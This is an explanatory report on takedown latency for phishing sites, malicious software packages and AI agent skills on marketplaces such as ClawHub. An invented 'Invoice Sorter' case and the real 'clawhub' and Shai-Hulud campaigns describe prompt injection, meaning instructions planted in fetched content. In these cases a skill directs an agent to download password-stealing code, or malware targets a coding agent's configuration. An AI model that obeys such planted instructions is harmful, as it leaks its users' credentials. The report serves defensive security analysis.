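# Takedown Speed and Platform Duties When AI Agents Use Public Registries and Marketplaces

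## What a takedown is and what AI agents fetch from public platforms

In a takedown, the host of a malicious website, software package, agent tool or account removes or suspends it, usually because someone has complained. Takedowns developed in response to phishing, in which a fake login page collects people's passwords, and to malware that attackers upload to the public libraries where programmers get their code. Such an item does harm as long as it stays up, so speed has always mattered.

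AI agents now open the same pages and install from the same libraries as people do, often without supervision. Hosts settled into their current pace of takedowns when their visitors were human, and it is unclear whether that pace is fast enough for agents.

### What an AI agent is

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or calling an outside service. A language model receives a task, plans, and writes a request, for example to open a certain page. An ordinary program called the runtime carries out the request and returns the result as text. The model uses that text to write its next request, and so on until the task is done. Whatever the agent fetches therefore enters the same stream of text as its owner's instructions. Someone can exploit this by planting instructions in the fetched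 material, which security researchers call prompt injection.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test for the 30 widely used products it catalogues. To qualify, a system had to do most of a task by itself, break a broad goal into steps, make changes on a computer, and handle vague instructions. Twelve of the 30 were chat applications with tools, five worked mainly through a browser, and thirteen automated office workflows.

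Many agents can ask for approval before each action, but many users turn this off. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, new users approved all actions automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, and users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. An unattended agent is one that works without a person approving each step.

### What agents draw on, and who runs it

Any web page has an owner, a hosting company whose servers hold it, and a registrar that sold the domain name. A notice is a report that asks a platform or host to remove a specific item, and whoever receives it may only pass it on. In 2024 an attacker used the address pythanhosted.org, one letter away from the address that serves files for PyPI, the public index of Python packages. According to PyPI's *Malware Distribution and Domain Abuse* (2024), the registrar answered on 29 March that it had notified the domain's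 holder, who was presumably the attacker. On 4 April the domain lost its nameservers, without which an address does not work.

PyPI is a registry, a public index from which people and programs install software packages by name. The Python Software Foundation, a non-profit, runs it. Its JavaScript counterpart, npm, belongs to GitHub, which Microsoft owns. Much of the software industry relies on PyPI. At the end of 2024 it had only one full-time security employee, alongside volunteer administrators, according to PyPI's *Project Quarantine* (2024).

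Agents also have sources made for them. A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent loads to learn a task. An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to agents through a shared interface, the Model Context Protocol. A tool marketplace is a public catalogue of skills, MCP servers or plugins. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) reports that one marketplace grew from 15,082 skills to 73,193 in a month, and that a count across three platforms and GitHub reached 238,180 by March 2026. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) started from 98,380 skills and confirmed 157 as malicious from their behaviour. That number is a minimum, since it would not include skills that hid their behaviour well enough.

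Two marketplaces come up often, ClawHub and skills.sh. ClawHub serves OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own machine. OpenClaw became a US non-profit foundation in 2026, with a small paid staff, volunteers, and full-time maintainers from the Chinese company Tencent whose work includes ClawHub. skills.sh comes from the web-hosting company Vercel, which handles questions about it on its own forum. ClawHub stores the files it lists, while skills.sh indexes skills in other people's code repositories (*Context Matters*, 2026), so Vercel can remove a listing while the files stay in those repositories. Many smaller catalogues are only lists of GitHub repositories (*Skills registry threat models*, 2026).

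A model hub is a site from which anyone can download model files, and Hugging Face runs the best-known one. Files in some model formats can run code when loaded, so a hub can also be a source of malware. A model provider is a company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, that runs a model as a service on its own machines, so it can refuse or filter requests or cut off a customer.

### One malicious skill, from upload to last copy

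In an invented case built from steps that real marketplaces document, somebody publishes a skill called Invoice Sorter on Monday at 09:00, on a marketplace that works like ClawHub. The skill does sort invoices, but its instructions also tell the agent to first fetch a helper program from an outside page, and the helper steals saved passwords. In May 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found two real skills of this kind on ClawHub, disguised as assistants for users of a stock-charting service.

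The marketplace scans the upload and finds nothing wrong. One of the two skills that Unit 42 found also had a "Pass". The marketplace then publishes the upload as a listing with a version number, much as OpenClaw's *How ClawHub Works* describes, and anyone can install it.

At 09:20 an agent is tidying the month's invoices for a bookkeeper who has gone into a meeting. It searches the marketplace, finds Invoice Sorter and installs it. The install is unpinned, meaning that it takes the newest version available instead of a fixed version that somebody has checked. The files go in a folder on the bookkeeper's machine, next to a small record of which version was installed, as they do with OpenClaw's own command-line tool.

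Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards Secure Agent Skills* how the contents then reach the model. At start-up, the runtime gives the model the name and description of every installed skill. If a task seems to match a description, the model reads that skill's full instructions. If the instructions call for a script, the runtime executes it and returns only the output, so the model never reads the code. In the bookkeeper's case, the instructions call for the helper, and the passwords have been stolen by 09:25.

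Nobody complains on Monday. A second catalogue, which builds its pages from the marketplace's public data, copies the skill. On Tuesday at 15:00 a security researcher reads the instructions, wonders about the outside page, and presses the report button. According to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, any signed-in ClawHub user can do this. The detection delay, which is the time from an item's publication to the first report or alert about it, is 30 hours in this case.

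At 17:00 a moderator quarantines the skill, a reversible step that leaves it on the platform but stops anyone from installing it. The handling time is the time from the first report to removal or quarantine, here two hours. Takedown latency is the time from publication until the item is no longer available at its source, here 32 hours. It is the sum of the time before the first report and the handling time. On Wednesday the moderator deletes the listing and bans the account, which adds nothing to the latency because nobody could install the skill after the quarantine.

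Studies usually publish an item's lifetime, meaning how long researchers observed it to be reachable, and they usually start counting at the first report. A research team that learned of Invoice Sorter from Tuesday's report would have recorded a lifetime of two hours, although its takedown latency was 32 hours. Measured lifetimes of phishing sites can differ from their takedown latency in the same way.

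Moderators can quarantine a project quickly because a mistake does little harm. Before PyPI had quarantine, its administrators' main tool was complete removal, which was hard to undo. Between August and the end of December 2024 they quarantined about 140 projects and cleared one, whose owner had obfuscated the code, which PyPI prohibits, and then fixed it. PyPI (2025) has since begun to publish each project's status in a form that installers can read. Some platforms also commit to a response time. Microsoft states in Visual Studio Code's *Extension runtime security* that its team responds to a report about an extension within one business day. That commitment covers only the first response and does not shorten the detection delay, which in the invented case was 15 times as long as the handling.

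A cooldown is an installer setting that allows time for detection by refusing any version published less than a chosen time ago. Package managers have begun to adopt windows of 24 to 72 hours, according to *Skills registry threat models*, though few skill marketplaces have followed. Any such window would have blocked the bookkeeper's install at 09:20 on Monday. A 24-hour window would have let Invoice Sorter through from 09:00 on Tuesday, eight hours before the quarantine, while a 72-hour window would have kept it blocked until the episode was over. These benefits depend on somebody examining new uploads during the wait. If the first report had come from a victim, a longer wait would only have postponed that report.

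On Wednesday a security company adds the address of the outside page to a blocklist, a list of known bad items that browsers, installers or agents check before opening them. Programs that check the list will no longer fetch the helper, even if the skill itself is still available, but other programs get no protection from it.

The second catalogue drops its copy on Friday, after receiving its own notice, but the bookkeeper's copy is still there. Removing it remotely would take revocation, a signal that disables or removes copies already installed. Microsoft can do this for its editor. Once it has verified a report of a malicious extension, it removes the extension from the marketplace and adds it to a block list, and the editor uninstalls it from users' machines. Li and colleagues found no such mechanism in the skills framework. ClawHub does use the word "revoked", but OpenClaw applies it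 there to a listing that the public can no longer install, not to copies already installed.

So the last copy of Invoice Sorter remains until the bookkeeper clears out the folder, say three weeks later. A skill can also write lines into the standing instructions that an agent reads at every start, so Li and colleagues do not consider deleting a skill a sufficient remedy. The stolen passwords keep working until somebody changes them. Meanwhile, the attacker has probably published the same folder under another name, a practice that *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) records, and the 32 hours start again for the new listing.

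### Where a person might have stopped

Doing the job by hand would have given the bookkeeper several chances to stop. An unattended agent passes some of these without any check and handles others differently.

| Point on the way | What might stop a person | What happens with an unattended agent |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a page | A full-screen browser warning that the site is dangerous | No warning appears if the agent fetches the page with a command or script and no browser |
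| Reading a name | A misspelt address or an unfamiliar package | No step calls for a second look; it depends on the model |
| Viewing the listing | An unknown publisher, no reviews, an upload from this morning | The agent skips the page if it installs by command |
| Reading the instructions | A demand to fetch and run something from elsewhere | The text reaches the model as instructions to follow |
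| Installing | A prompt asking whether to trust the publisher or run the command | Nobody answers it; the install goes ahead, or an automated check decides |
| Updating | A moment's doubt, or plain delay | New content can arrive under the old approval |

The odd name in the row on names can also come from the agent itself. Models sometimes write the name of a package that does not exist, and attackers watch for such names and register them. Li and colleagues trace the problem with updates to the approval, which attaches to the skill's name and not to the content that the user agreed to.

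The install prompt may never have given users much protection. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of the prompts they see. Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers and slipped one plainly dangerous command into each of their sessions. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while the automated check that now replaces the prompts by default caught 89%. Anthropic was defending its own product decision, but the software developer Simon Willison, who has no stake in it, agrees that constant confirmation wears people out and that the automated check is the better choice. He worries about the 11% it misses, and more about instructions hidden in the material an agent reads, which is how Invoice Sorter works. An unattended agent with a good automated check may therefore lose little protection at the prompt. The protection is lost earlier,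 at the warning page and the listing, where a person could have learned that an item was new, unknown or already reported.

The best available evidence on how fast takedowns work comes from studies of phishing sites and malicious packages. Researchers have timed many of these removals over many years, while skill marketplaces are barely a year old. Most of the studies measured human victims, who arrive at human speed and meet at least some of the checks in the table.

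## How long phishing sites stay up and what decides it

Measuring how long a phishing site stays up requires a feed of reported addresses, a program that keeps visiting them, and a rule for deciding when a site is down. The feed usually comes from a clearing house that gathers suspicious links from banks, security companies and the public. The measured time runs from when a report reaches the clearing house to when the program finds the page gone.

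Moore and Clayton (2007), in *Examining the Impact of Website Take-down on Phishing*, took their addresses from PhishTank, where volunteers check whether reported pages are phishing pages. Over eight weeks in early 2007, their program visited each address twice an hour. If the server replied that the page did not exist, they counted the site as down. If the server did not reply, the program kept trying for at least 48 hours, so that they would not count a brief outage as a takedown. The program also took a fingerprint of each page. The phishing pages never changed while they were live, so a new fingerprint meant that somebody had removed the page or replaced it with a generic one.

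Because many people report the same phishing site, often under slightly different addresses, Moore and Clayton counted two reports as one site if they shared a domain, imitated the same bank and arrived within two days of each other. They also separated out the sites of one large gang, rock-phish, which worked differently. The remaining 1,695 ordinary phishing sites had a mean lifetime of 62 hours and a median of 20 hours.

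Moore and Clayton then estimated how many people a site catches in that time. Some of the hacked web servers published visitor statistics, which for twenty sites showed how many people each day reached the page thanking them for their details. The average was 21 on the day of the report and 15 the next day. Not all of these people were victims. Attackers had left 414 sets of submitted details publicly readable, and about half were plainly invented by people who had seen through the fake. Moore and Clayton concluded that a site collects about 18 victims if it disappears within a day of the report, and 8 more for each further day. The sample was small, and the daily numbers varied widely. One site, which they left out because its data had gaps, drew more than 500 responses in a single day.

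### Why the mean is three times the median

Half of the sites were gone within 20 hours of the report, but the longest-lived stayed up for more than seventeen weeks. A few sites like that pull the mean far above the median. Moore and Clayton found that the lifetimes fit a lognormal distribution, meaning their logarithms follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. With lifetimes in hours and natural logarithms, they estimated the curve's mean (mu) at 3.011 and its standard deviation (sigma) at 1.467.

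The logarithms of the sites' lifetimes follow a bell curve centred on 3.011. Half of them fall below that value, so the median lifetime is e^3.011, or 20.3 hours.

The mean is higher than the median because undoing the logarithm stretches the upper half of the curve far more than the lower half. A site one standard deviation above the centre lasts 88 hours, 68 more than the median, while a site one standard deviation below it lasts 4.7 hours, 16 fewer than the median. The mean of a lognormal distribution is e^(mu + sigma²/2). Here sigma²/2 is 1.076, so the mean is e^4.087, or 59.6 hours.

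On the same curve, about one site in thirteen should stay up for more than a week. A week is 168 hours, and the natural logarithm of 168 is 5.124. That is 2.113 above the centre, or 1.44 standard deviations, and 7.5% of a bell curve lies above that point.

| | Lognormal formula | Sites observed in 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Median lifetime | 20.3 hours | 19.5 hours |
| Mean lifetime | 59.6 hours | 61.7 hours |
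| Still up after 24 hours | 45% | 43% |
| Still up after 48 hours | 28% | 28% |
| Sites lasting more than 17 weeks | 0.6 expected | at least 1 |

Under the simpler assumption that every site faces the same risk of removal in every hour, a median lifetime of 20 hours would give a mean of 29 hours, and only one site in 300 would last a week.

Moore and Clayton explain the lognormal shape by the conditions a takedown has to meet. Somebody must detect the site, the host may not be used to such requests, and the bank may not have a working relationship with the police in that country. If each condition that goes badly multiplies the delay, so that an inexperienced host triples it and a missing police contact doubles it, a lifetime is a product of several independent factors and its logarithm is a sum. Sums of many independent quantities tend towards a bell curve, so the logarithms of the lifetimes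 do too. If each condition merely added a few hours, the lifetimes themselves would form a bell curve, and hardly any site would last for months.

A good fit does not prove that the delays arise this way. A mix of sites that someone is trying to take down and sites that no one has noticed could produce a similar tail, and evidence from 2008 suggests this explanation.

Whatever its cause, the tail makes the median lifetime a poor guide to harm. Weighting each site by its lifetime moves the centre of the bell curve of log lifetimes from mu to mu + sigma², here from 3.011 to 5.163, which corresponds to 175 hours. So only one site in thirteen lasts longer than a week, but those sites make up half of all the hours that phishing pages are up. If victims keep arriving at 8 a day, those sites account for about a third of the victims.

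Phishing depends on spam to bring visitors, and Moore and Clayton (2008) remark in *The Impact of Incentives on Notice and Take-down* that a months-old site does little harm once the spam has stopped. Some sites do keep collecting responses, however. A fake PayPal page on the website of the Niger Water Basin Authority drew a steady stream of them for a month and a half.

An agent can reach an old phishing page through a search result or a link in a document, without a spam email, so its chance of landing on a live fake depends on how many are up at that moment. Long-lived sites make up a larger share of the sites up at any moment than of newly reported sites. Moore and Clayton found 25 ordinary phishing sites up at midnight on 1 October 2007, and six of them were still up four weeks later. By the lognormal formula, less than 1% of newly reported sites would last that long.

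### What later studies timed

In *7 Days Later*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) measured how long 286,237 phishing addresses stayed up. They collected the addresses over five months from the feed of the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association. An automated browser visited each address every 30 minutes, and a site counted as down after three failed visits in a row. The mean lifetime was 54 hours and the median was 5.46 hours.

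Compared with 2007, the median had dropped by almost three quarters but the mean by only an eighth. If these figures are right, easy sites now disappear much faster, while hard-to-remove ones disappear hardly any faster. However, the reported means are inconsistent. Lee and colleagues also give a mean of 55.9 hours for the addresses on Google's blocklist and 36.0 hours for the rest, which combine to about 40 hours, not the reported overall mean of 54.

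Google Safe Browsing, the blocklist behind the warnings in Chrome, Safari and Firefox, listed 18.4% of the addresses, after 4.5 days on average. In 84% of those cases the site was already down by then, so only about 3 in 100 addresses were listed while their pages were still up. An agent that checked this list before opening a link would have had little protection.

Blocklists can work much faster than that. For *PhishTime* (2020), Oest, Safaei and colleagues built 2,862 harmless imitations of PayPal pages and reported them directly to the major browsers' blocklists. The average response to simple pages was as short as 55 minutes, but common tricks, such as sending visitors through a link shortener, stretched it to as much as 2 hours and 58 minutes. In Lee and colleagues' data, by contrast, Google had to find the sites itself. Lee and colleagues suggest that it may have missed so many because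 it does not belong to the APWG and cannot see its feed.

An impersonated firm can also time victims' visits from its own logs, because many phishing pages load a logo or script from the firm's servers or send victims on to its real site afterwards. *Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) used such logs from a major financial services company to follow 4.8 million victims over a year. The average attack lasted 21 hours from the first victim to the last. Anti-phishing organisations detected it about nine hours after the first victim, and browser warnings peaked seven hours after that. Of the victims' visits, 38% came after detection. The largest 10% of attacks drew 89% of the victims, and some ran for as long as nine months on a single hijacked domain. Harm was thus even more concentrated than the 2007 lifetimes suggest.

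*Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (Lim, Sommese and colleagues, 2025) studied domain names instead of pages. It collected 690,502 domains that had hosted phishing and judged that attackers had registered 66% of them for that purpose. For those domains, the median time from registration to appearance on a blocklist was 16.3 days. This is an upper limit on the detection delay, since an attacker can buy a name and leave it unused for a while. For legitimate domains that attackers had broken into, the median was 86 days, but that is a poor measure of detection speed because it counts from when the legitimate owner registered the name. After detection, a domain stayed registered for another 11.5 days on average. The phishing page may have gone offline long before that, but the attacker could still put up another on the same domain.

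### What the clocks leave out

The studies started and stopped their clocks at different events, so their results are not rival estimates of one quantity.

| Study | Clock starts | Clock stops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore and Clayton, 2007 | Report to PhishTank | Page gone or changed | Mean 62 hours, median 20 |
| Lee and colleagues | Report to the APWG | Three failed visits | Mean 54 hours, median 5.5 |
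| Oest and colleagues, on victims | First victim's visit | Last victim's visit | Mean 21 hours |
| Oest and colleagues, on blocklists | The researchers' own report | Browser warning appears | Averages from 55 minutes to about 3 hours |
| Lim and colleagues | Registration of the domain | Appearance on a blocklist | Median 16.3 days |

Measuring lifetime from the report leaves out the detection delay, which was most of Invoice Sorter's time on the marketplace. The victim study found an average of nine hours between the first victim and detection, which is longer than Lee and colleagues' median lifetime. Yet they cite that study to support treating the time before the report as negligible.

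Lifetime figures also depend on how researchers count sites that are already down when first checked. In 2007 Moore and Clayton left these sites out because they could not tell a removed fake from a mistyped address. This excluded some of the fastest takedowns, since about half of the fakes on Yahoo's free hosting service were gone before they appeared in PhishTank. In 2008 they counted such sites as having a lifetime of zero, and the median for ordinary phishing fell to zero, which shows that the counting rule can move the median by 20 hours.

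Duplicates matter just as much. The rock-phish gang put a unique address in each of its e-mails, and PhishTank received 18,680 reports for only 421 sites. Counting addresses would have overstated the gang's sites about 44-fold. Lee and colleagues count addresses, and theirs were on about 90,000 domains. When a registrar suspends a domain with fifty reported addresses, that counts as fifty takedowns, all equally fast or slow.

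Finally, a crawler can detect that a page is gone but not who removed it. In Lee and colleagues' data, 67% of the domains ended with a name that no longer resolved and 27% with a missing page. A registrar can cause the first and a host the second, but an attacker who has finished can cause either. Sites impersonating the US Postal Service had a median lifetime of only 1.76 hours, which Lee and colleagues interpret as a sign of fast, aggressive campaigns. If they are right, attackers may have abandoned some of those sites. Crawlers can also record a working site as down, because some phishing pages show an error message to visitors who look like crawlers and the fake page to everyone else.

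Most of these errors make takedown look better than it is. Starting the clock late, counting abandoned sites as takedowns and missing hidden pages all shorten the measured lifetime or credit defenders with removals they did not make. Only excluding sites that were already down when first checked clearly makes takedown look worse. None of these errors accounts for the long tail, because they cannot make a short-lived site appear to stay up for weeks.

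### Known sites and missed sites

In a 2008 paper, Moore and Clayton examined why some phishing sites disappear in hours and others in weeks. They followed attacks on two well-known brands of one e-commerce company during January 2008. They had reports from several sources, including the company's own list, so they could identify the fakes the company didn't know about.

Of the 395 fake sites on free hosting services, the 240 that the company knew about stayed up for 4.3 hours on average, while the 155 it had missed stayed up for 114.7 hours. The pattern was similar on servers that attackers had broken into, where 105 known sites averaged 3.5 hours and 88 missed ones averaged 103.8 hours. On the free services, the missed sites made up 39% of the total but about 95% of the total uptime.

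The difference is probably real, because any counting bias should have pushed it the other way. A site that stays up for a long time has more chances to reach the company's list, which should make the known sites look longer-lived, but they were shorter-lived. The difference may also explain the long tail, much of which may consist of sites whose removal nobody had requested. In Harvard Magazine's *Tyler Moore explains how the bad guys take over personal computers*, Moore later said that sites unknown to the takedown company account for more than half of all the time that phishing sites are up. He said takedown companies could cut that time in half by sharing their reports, but he had not been able to persuade them.

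Moore and Clayton then compared phishing with other criminal websites, which differ in who wants them removed. These included fake escrow agents, which pretend to hold a buyer's money until the goods arrive but keep it, and mule-recruitment sites, which offer jobs forwarding stolen money. In fast-flux hosting, one domain name points to a changing set of hijacked computers, sometimes a new set every 20 minutes. Removing any one computer does not take the site down, so the only practical remedy is for the registrar to suspend the name.

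| Type of site | Who asked for its removal | Mean lifetime (hours) | Median (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing on free hosting, known to the firm | The impersonated firm | 4.3 | 0 |
| Phishing on fast-flux, all brands | Mostly the impersonated banks | 96 | 25.5 |
| Fake escrow agents | Volunteers | 222 | 24.5 |
| Mule recruitment | Volunteers, as a low priority | 308 | 188 |
| Child sexual abuse images | Hotlines and police, country by country | 719 | 288 |
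| Illegal pharmacies on fast-flux | Apparently nobody | 1,371 | 1,405 |

The law explains little of this ranking. At the time, no statute specified what a phishing notice must contain or what would happen to a host that ignored it, and courts were almost never involved. Child sexual abuse images are illegal nearly everywhere, yet they stayed up for a month on average. Moore and Clayton attribute the delay to how complaints are routed. A bank writes directly to the host, wherever it is. The Internet Watch Foundation, the British hotline for such images, passed foreign cases to the police or hotline of the country concerned and took no further action. The foundation told Moore and Clayton that contacting foreign hosts would mean treading on other people's toes.

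### How a removal request works

*Taking Down Websites to Prevent Crime* (Hutchings, Clayton and Anderson, 2016) reports interviews with 24 people from 18 organisations who remove websites or receive requests to do so. The interviewees came from specialist takedown companies, impersonated firms, British police and service providers.

Getting a phishing site removed starts with working out how the attacker is hosting it. One takedown company estimated that 80% of phishing pages sat on hacked legitimate sites, 10% on free hosting and 10% on paid hosting. A takedown notice can go to the hacked site's owner, to the hosting company, or to the registrar if the attacker bought the domain name. The notice is only a request, but it usually works because criminal use breaks the provider's terms of service, so the provider can act without a court order.

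Takedown companies are good at this because they adapt to each recipient. One provider wants a ticket in its own system, another an encrypted list of addresses, and a third a telephone call in Mandarin. The companies also automate their reports and build relationships with the staff who read them. Police officers tend to send their own standard form. One officer said that registrars answer about 80% of police requests by asking for a court order, and some providers had grown wary after police threatened them. When a case crosses a border, the formal route through foreign police can take three months. The five interviewees from takedown companies had removed about a million sites between them, and the six police officers about 3,000. Hutchings and colleagues warn that organisations count differently, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

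The interviews also show that impersonated firms typically pursue only sites that use their own name. Mule-recruitment sites harm the whole banking industry, so no single bank takes them on. Some firms do not pursue every site that impersonates them, since a new one soon replaces it. They prefer to spend the money on blocking the use of stolen passwords.

Fast takedown also risks removing legitimate sites. Two interviewees called mistaken removals extremely rare, but seven others described legitimate sites going down by accident. One takedown company estimated that a fifth of hosting companies shut down the entire site when an attacker has added a page to it, so the owner loses the legitimate pages too. Hosts also receive takedown requests aimed at competitors, and many barely check the requests they get. Moore and Clayton describe a Dutch experiment from 2004 in which researchers posted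 an out-of-copyright text from 1871 with ten internet providers, then sent false copyright complaints about it. Seven providers removed the text, within 3 hours to 3 days. Some had lost the first complaint and acted only on the second.

### Motive against technique

Moore and Clayton conclude that the incentives of the party asking for removal matter more than any other factor, including the legal penalties and the attacker's methods. Their best evidence is in the table's two fast-flux rows, where pharmacy sites stayed up 14 times as long as phishing sites that used the same hosting technique.

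Mule-recruitment sites seem to come down faster when they imitate a real company that acts against them. In early October 2007, one group of recruiters set up sites under seven domain names that imitated the real Draper Investment Company. All seven disappeared together on 9 October, after 40 hours on average, apparently because the company had acted. On 17 October the same design reappeared under the name of Cronos Investment, a company that does not exist, and those twelve sites lasted 214 hours on average. Other impersonated companies only posted a warning on their own websites, and fakes of one of them, Lux Capital, lasted 721 hours.

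The attacker's technique affects how long a phishing site stays up. In Moore and Clayton's final comparison, rock-phish and fast-flux sites lasted 70 to 96 hours, 1.5 to 2 times as long as the 48 hours for all ordinary phishing sites in their sample. The comparison lists ordinary phishing at 4 hours, but that figure covers only sites that one company knew about, while the 70 to 96 hours cover all brands, whether or not the banks had noticed the site. In the 2007 data, fast-flux domains lasted about three times as long as ordinary sites, and both of these ratios are well below 14.

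Newer evidence that phishers' techniques keep sites up longer is weaker than it appears. Lee and colleagues report that phishing sites that changed their appearance more than 100 times had a median lifetime of 17 days, against 1.93 hours for sites that changed once. They take this to show that changing the page helps it evade detection. But their browser checked each site only once every half hour, so it could not have recorded 100 changes on a site that lasted less than 50 hours. Sites that stay up longer will have more recorded changes even if the changes don't help them survive.

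A harder objection is that motive doesn't explain the largest gap in the 2008 data. The same company, with the same losses at stake, removed the fake sites it knew about in 4.3 hours, while those it didn't know about stayed up for 114.7 hours. Technique can matter here too, because an attacker who shows crawlers an error page keeps the company from learning of the site. The pharmacy sites show what happens when nobody requests a takedown, so they are weak evidence about the effect of motive. The hotlines for child abuse images had a strong motive but no direct contact with the host.

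How quickly a phishing site comes down also depends on who receives the takedown notice. Attackers discovered the free Italian host alice.it in April 2007, and it removed none of their sites until early May, after which it acted promptly. Registrars of Hong Kong and Chinese domains were also slow during their first month of rock-phish attacks. Moore and Clayton describe hosts and registrars that have learned to respond quickly as "clued up", and suspect that attackers benefit from moving to ones that have not.

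Takedown speed therefore depends more on the motive of whoever wants the site removed than on the attacker's technique, but motive alone is not enough. A site comes down quickly when somebody knows about it, is harmed by it, and can reach a host that has dealt with the problem before. Agent marketplaces are new hosts, and many malicious skills don't impersonate a firm that would complain. The two fake stock-charting assistants on ClawHub used the name of a real service, which had a reason to object, but Invoice Sorter imitated nobody. Unless the marketplace finds such a skill itself, removal depends on researchers and volunteers, as it did for the websites of fake escrow agents. Half of those sites were gone within about a day, but their mean lifetime was more than nine days.

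## How attackers come back after a removal

Volunteers who track fake escrow agents keep finding the same sites under new names. Moore and Clayton searched the web for 81 odd phrases that recurred on such sites. The searches found an average of 9.8 domains each, only 2.4 of which were on the volunteers' list. The fraudsters had changed the company's name and address but kept the text.

Attackers return in four main ways. They break into the same host again, upload the same material under a new name, switch to a spare machine, or use stolen credentials to publish through someone else's account. These methods take anywhere from seconds to weeks, and they differ in how many of the old visitors or users the attacker keeps.

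### The share of time an item is reachable

Suppose that an attacker republishes after every removal. Each copy stays up for the takedown latency, T, and the attacker then needs a time R to list the item again. One round lasts T + R, and the item is reachable for T of it. Over many rounds:

share of time reachable = T / (T + R)

If a marketplace takes 12 hours to remove a skill and the attacker needs one hour to re-list it, the skill is reachable for 12 hours out of every 13, or 92% of the time. Cutting the removal time to one hour lowers that share to 50%. If the attacker then automates the re-listing and returns in 6 minutes, the skill is reachable for one hour out of every 1.1, or 91% of the time, which is almost as much as before the marketplace made removal twelve times faster.

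The share depends only on the ratio of T to R. For a share of 10%, R must be nine times as long as T, which is nine hours if a takedown takes one hour and four and a half days if it takes twelve. When the times vary from round to round, the formula uses their means, not their medians, so a few very slow takedowns can offset the benefit of many fast ones.

The formula assumes that the attacker keeps only one copy up at a time. An attacker with five listings, each up half the time and independent of the others, has at least one up 97% of the time (1 − 0.5⁵). The formula may also overstate harm, because it counts every reachable hour equally, although an item at a new address may have lost most of its visitors.

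### Breaking into the same host again

Attackers can hack a website again if its owner deletes the phishing page but leaves the security hole open. In data from October 2007 to March 2008, Moore and Clayton found that about 22% of hacked phishing hosts were hacked again within 24 weeks. For sites with child sexual abuse images the figure was 41%, but that includes some free hosting accounts, where the offender only has to upload the images again.

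The second attacker is often someone else. *Evil Searching*, a Light Blue Touchpaper blog post about a later paper by Moore and Clayton, counts only second attacks that came at least a week after the first. About 10% of machines were attacked again within four weeks and 20% within six months. In 83% of these attacks the new page was in a different directory, which suggests that a different attacker used a different security hole.

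Some of the hacked sites published visitor statistics, including the search terms that had brought people to them. On 204 machines these included searches that hardly anyone but an attacker would make, such as those for a software version with a known hole or for the upload tools that earlier intruders leave behind. In 25 cases Moore and Clayton were already monitoring the statistics when a second break-in occurred, and 20 of the searches took place on the day of that break-in. Nearly half of the sites with such searches were broken into again within six months. Sites that publish their statistics may also be badly maintained, so the searches may not fully explain that rate.

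A public list of hacked sites does not seem to help attackers, even if they find hosts by searching. *Abuse Reporting and the Fight Against Cybercrime* (Jhaveri, Cetin and colleagues, 2017) cites research in which attackers returned less often to sites on PhishTank's public list than to sites that appeared only in private feeds. Publication probably does more to get owners to repair their sites than to help attackers find them.

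Lee and colleagues found a much lower rate of return in their 2025 data, with only 3.2% of the phishing addresses responding again after their crawler had counted them as down. This figure is not comparable with the 22% because it covers only returns at exactly the same address. The crawler was also designed to stop visiting an address once it had counted it as down, so it would have missed many later returns. Some of the 3.2% may also have been outages of an hour or two rather than takedowns.

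### Spare machines and new names

Removals seldom took the rock-phish gang offline, so it hardly needed to return. Each of its hijacked machines only relayed traffic to hidden servers, which held up to 20 fake bank sites. When a host cleaned up one machine, the gang's domain names pointed to another. Over eight weeks in 2007, Moore and Clayton counted 125 machines and 421 domains. Apart from one failure at the start, between 2 and 22 machines were working at any time.

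Moore and Clayton compared the number of machines that disappeared each day with the number that the gang added. The correlation was 0.74, so one number accounts for 55% (0.74 squared) of the day-to-day variation in the other. For domain names the correlation was only 0.34, which accounts for 12%. They suspect that the gang replaced machines automatically but bought domains by hand, since a domain costs money and a machine does not. The gang also kept buying domains while its old ones still worked, perhaps because spam filters had begun to block them. R cannot be calculated exactly from daily counts, because they don't show whether a replacement took minutes or most of a day.

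Defenders were also not acting together. The number of domains that registrars suspended on a given day was almost unrelated to the number of machines that hosts removed (a correlation of 0.14). A gang with spare domains and spare machines can survive uncoordinated removals indefinitely.

Attackers can replace removed content even more easily by uploading it again under a new name. Moore and Clayton note that phishing pages returned to free hosting services because those services did not check whether a "different" customer was uploading identical content. Skill marketplaces have the same problem. In early February 2026 ClawHub listed a skill called "clawhub", which posed as the marketplace's own command-line tool and had 7,743 downloads. According to *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign*, by the security company Snyk, a Snyk engineer identified the skill on 2 February, and it was gone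 from the marketplace on the 3rd. Later that day a colleague found a near copy, "clawdhub1", which had almost 100 installations and was still up when Snyk published its warning on 4 February.

R was therefore less than two days and possibly only hours. The attacker had little to rebuild, because the skill contained no malicious code. Its instructions sent Windows users to a password-protected archive on GitHub, which scanners could not open, and Mac users to a snippet on a code-sharing site. A new listing only had to link to such files. Snyk also links both skills to one ClawHub account, zaycv, which suggests that the marketplace removed the listing without banning its publisher.

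### Publishing with stolen credentials

An attacker who steals a developer's publishing credentials doesn't need a new package name and keeps the package's existing users. Since September 2025, a family of self-spreading programs called Shai-Hulud has done this on npm. When somebody installs an infected package, a script runs before the installation finishes and collects passwords and access tokens from the machine. If it finds a publishing token, it adds itself to the packages the victim maintains and releases new versions, which can infect other maintainers.

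On 19 May 2026 the attackers took over a single npm account, atool, whose packages are common in software that draws charts. SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud Strikes Again* (2026) counts 631 malicious versions of 314 packages in 22 minutes, while Unit 42 (2026) counts 639 versions of 323 packages in about an hour. One of the packages, echarts-for-react, had about 1.1 million downloads a week. The attackers numbered their versions above the latest genuine release, so unpinned installs picked them up automatically. The malicious script also targeted Claude Code's configuration files, which could let it affect what the coding agent does later.

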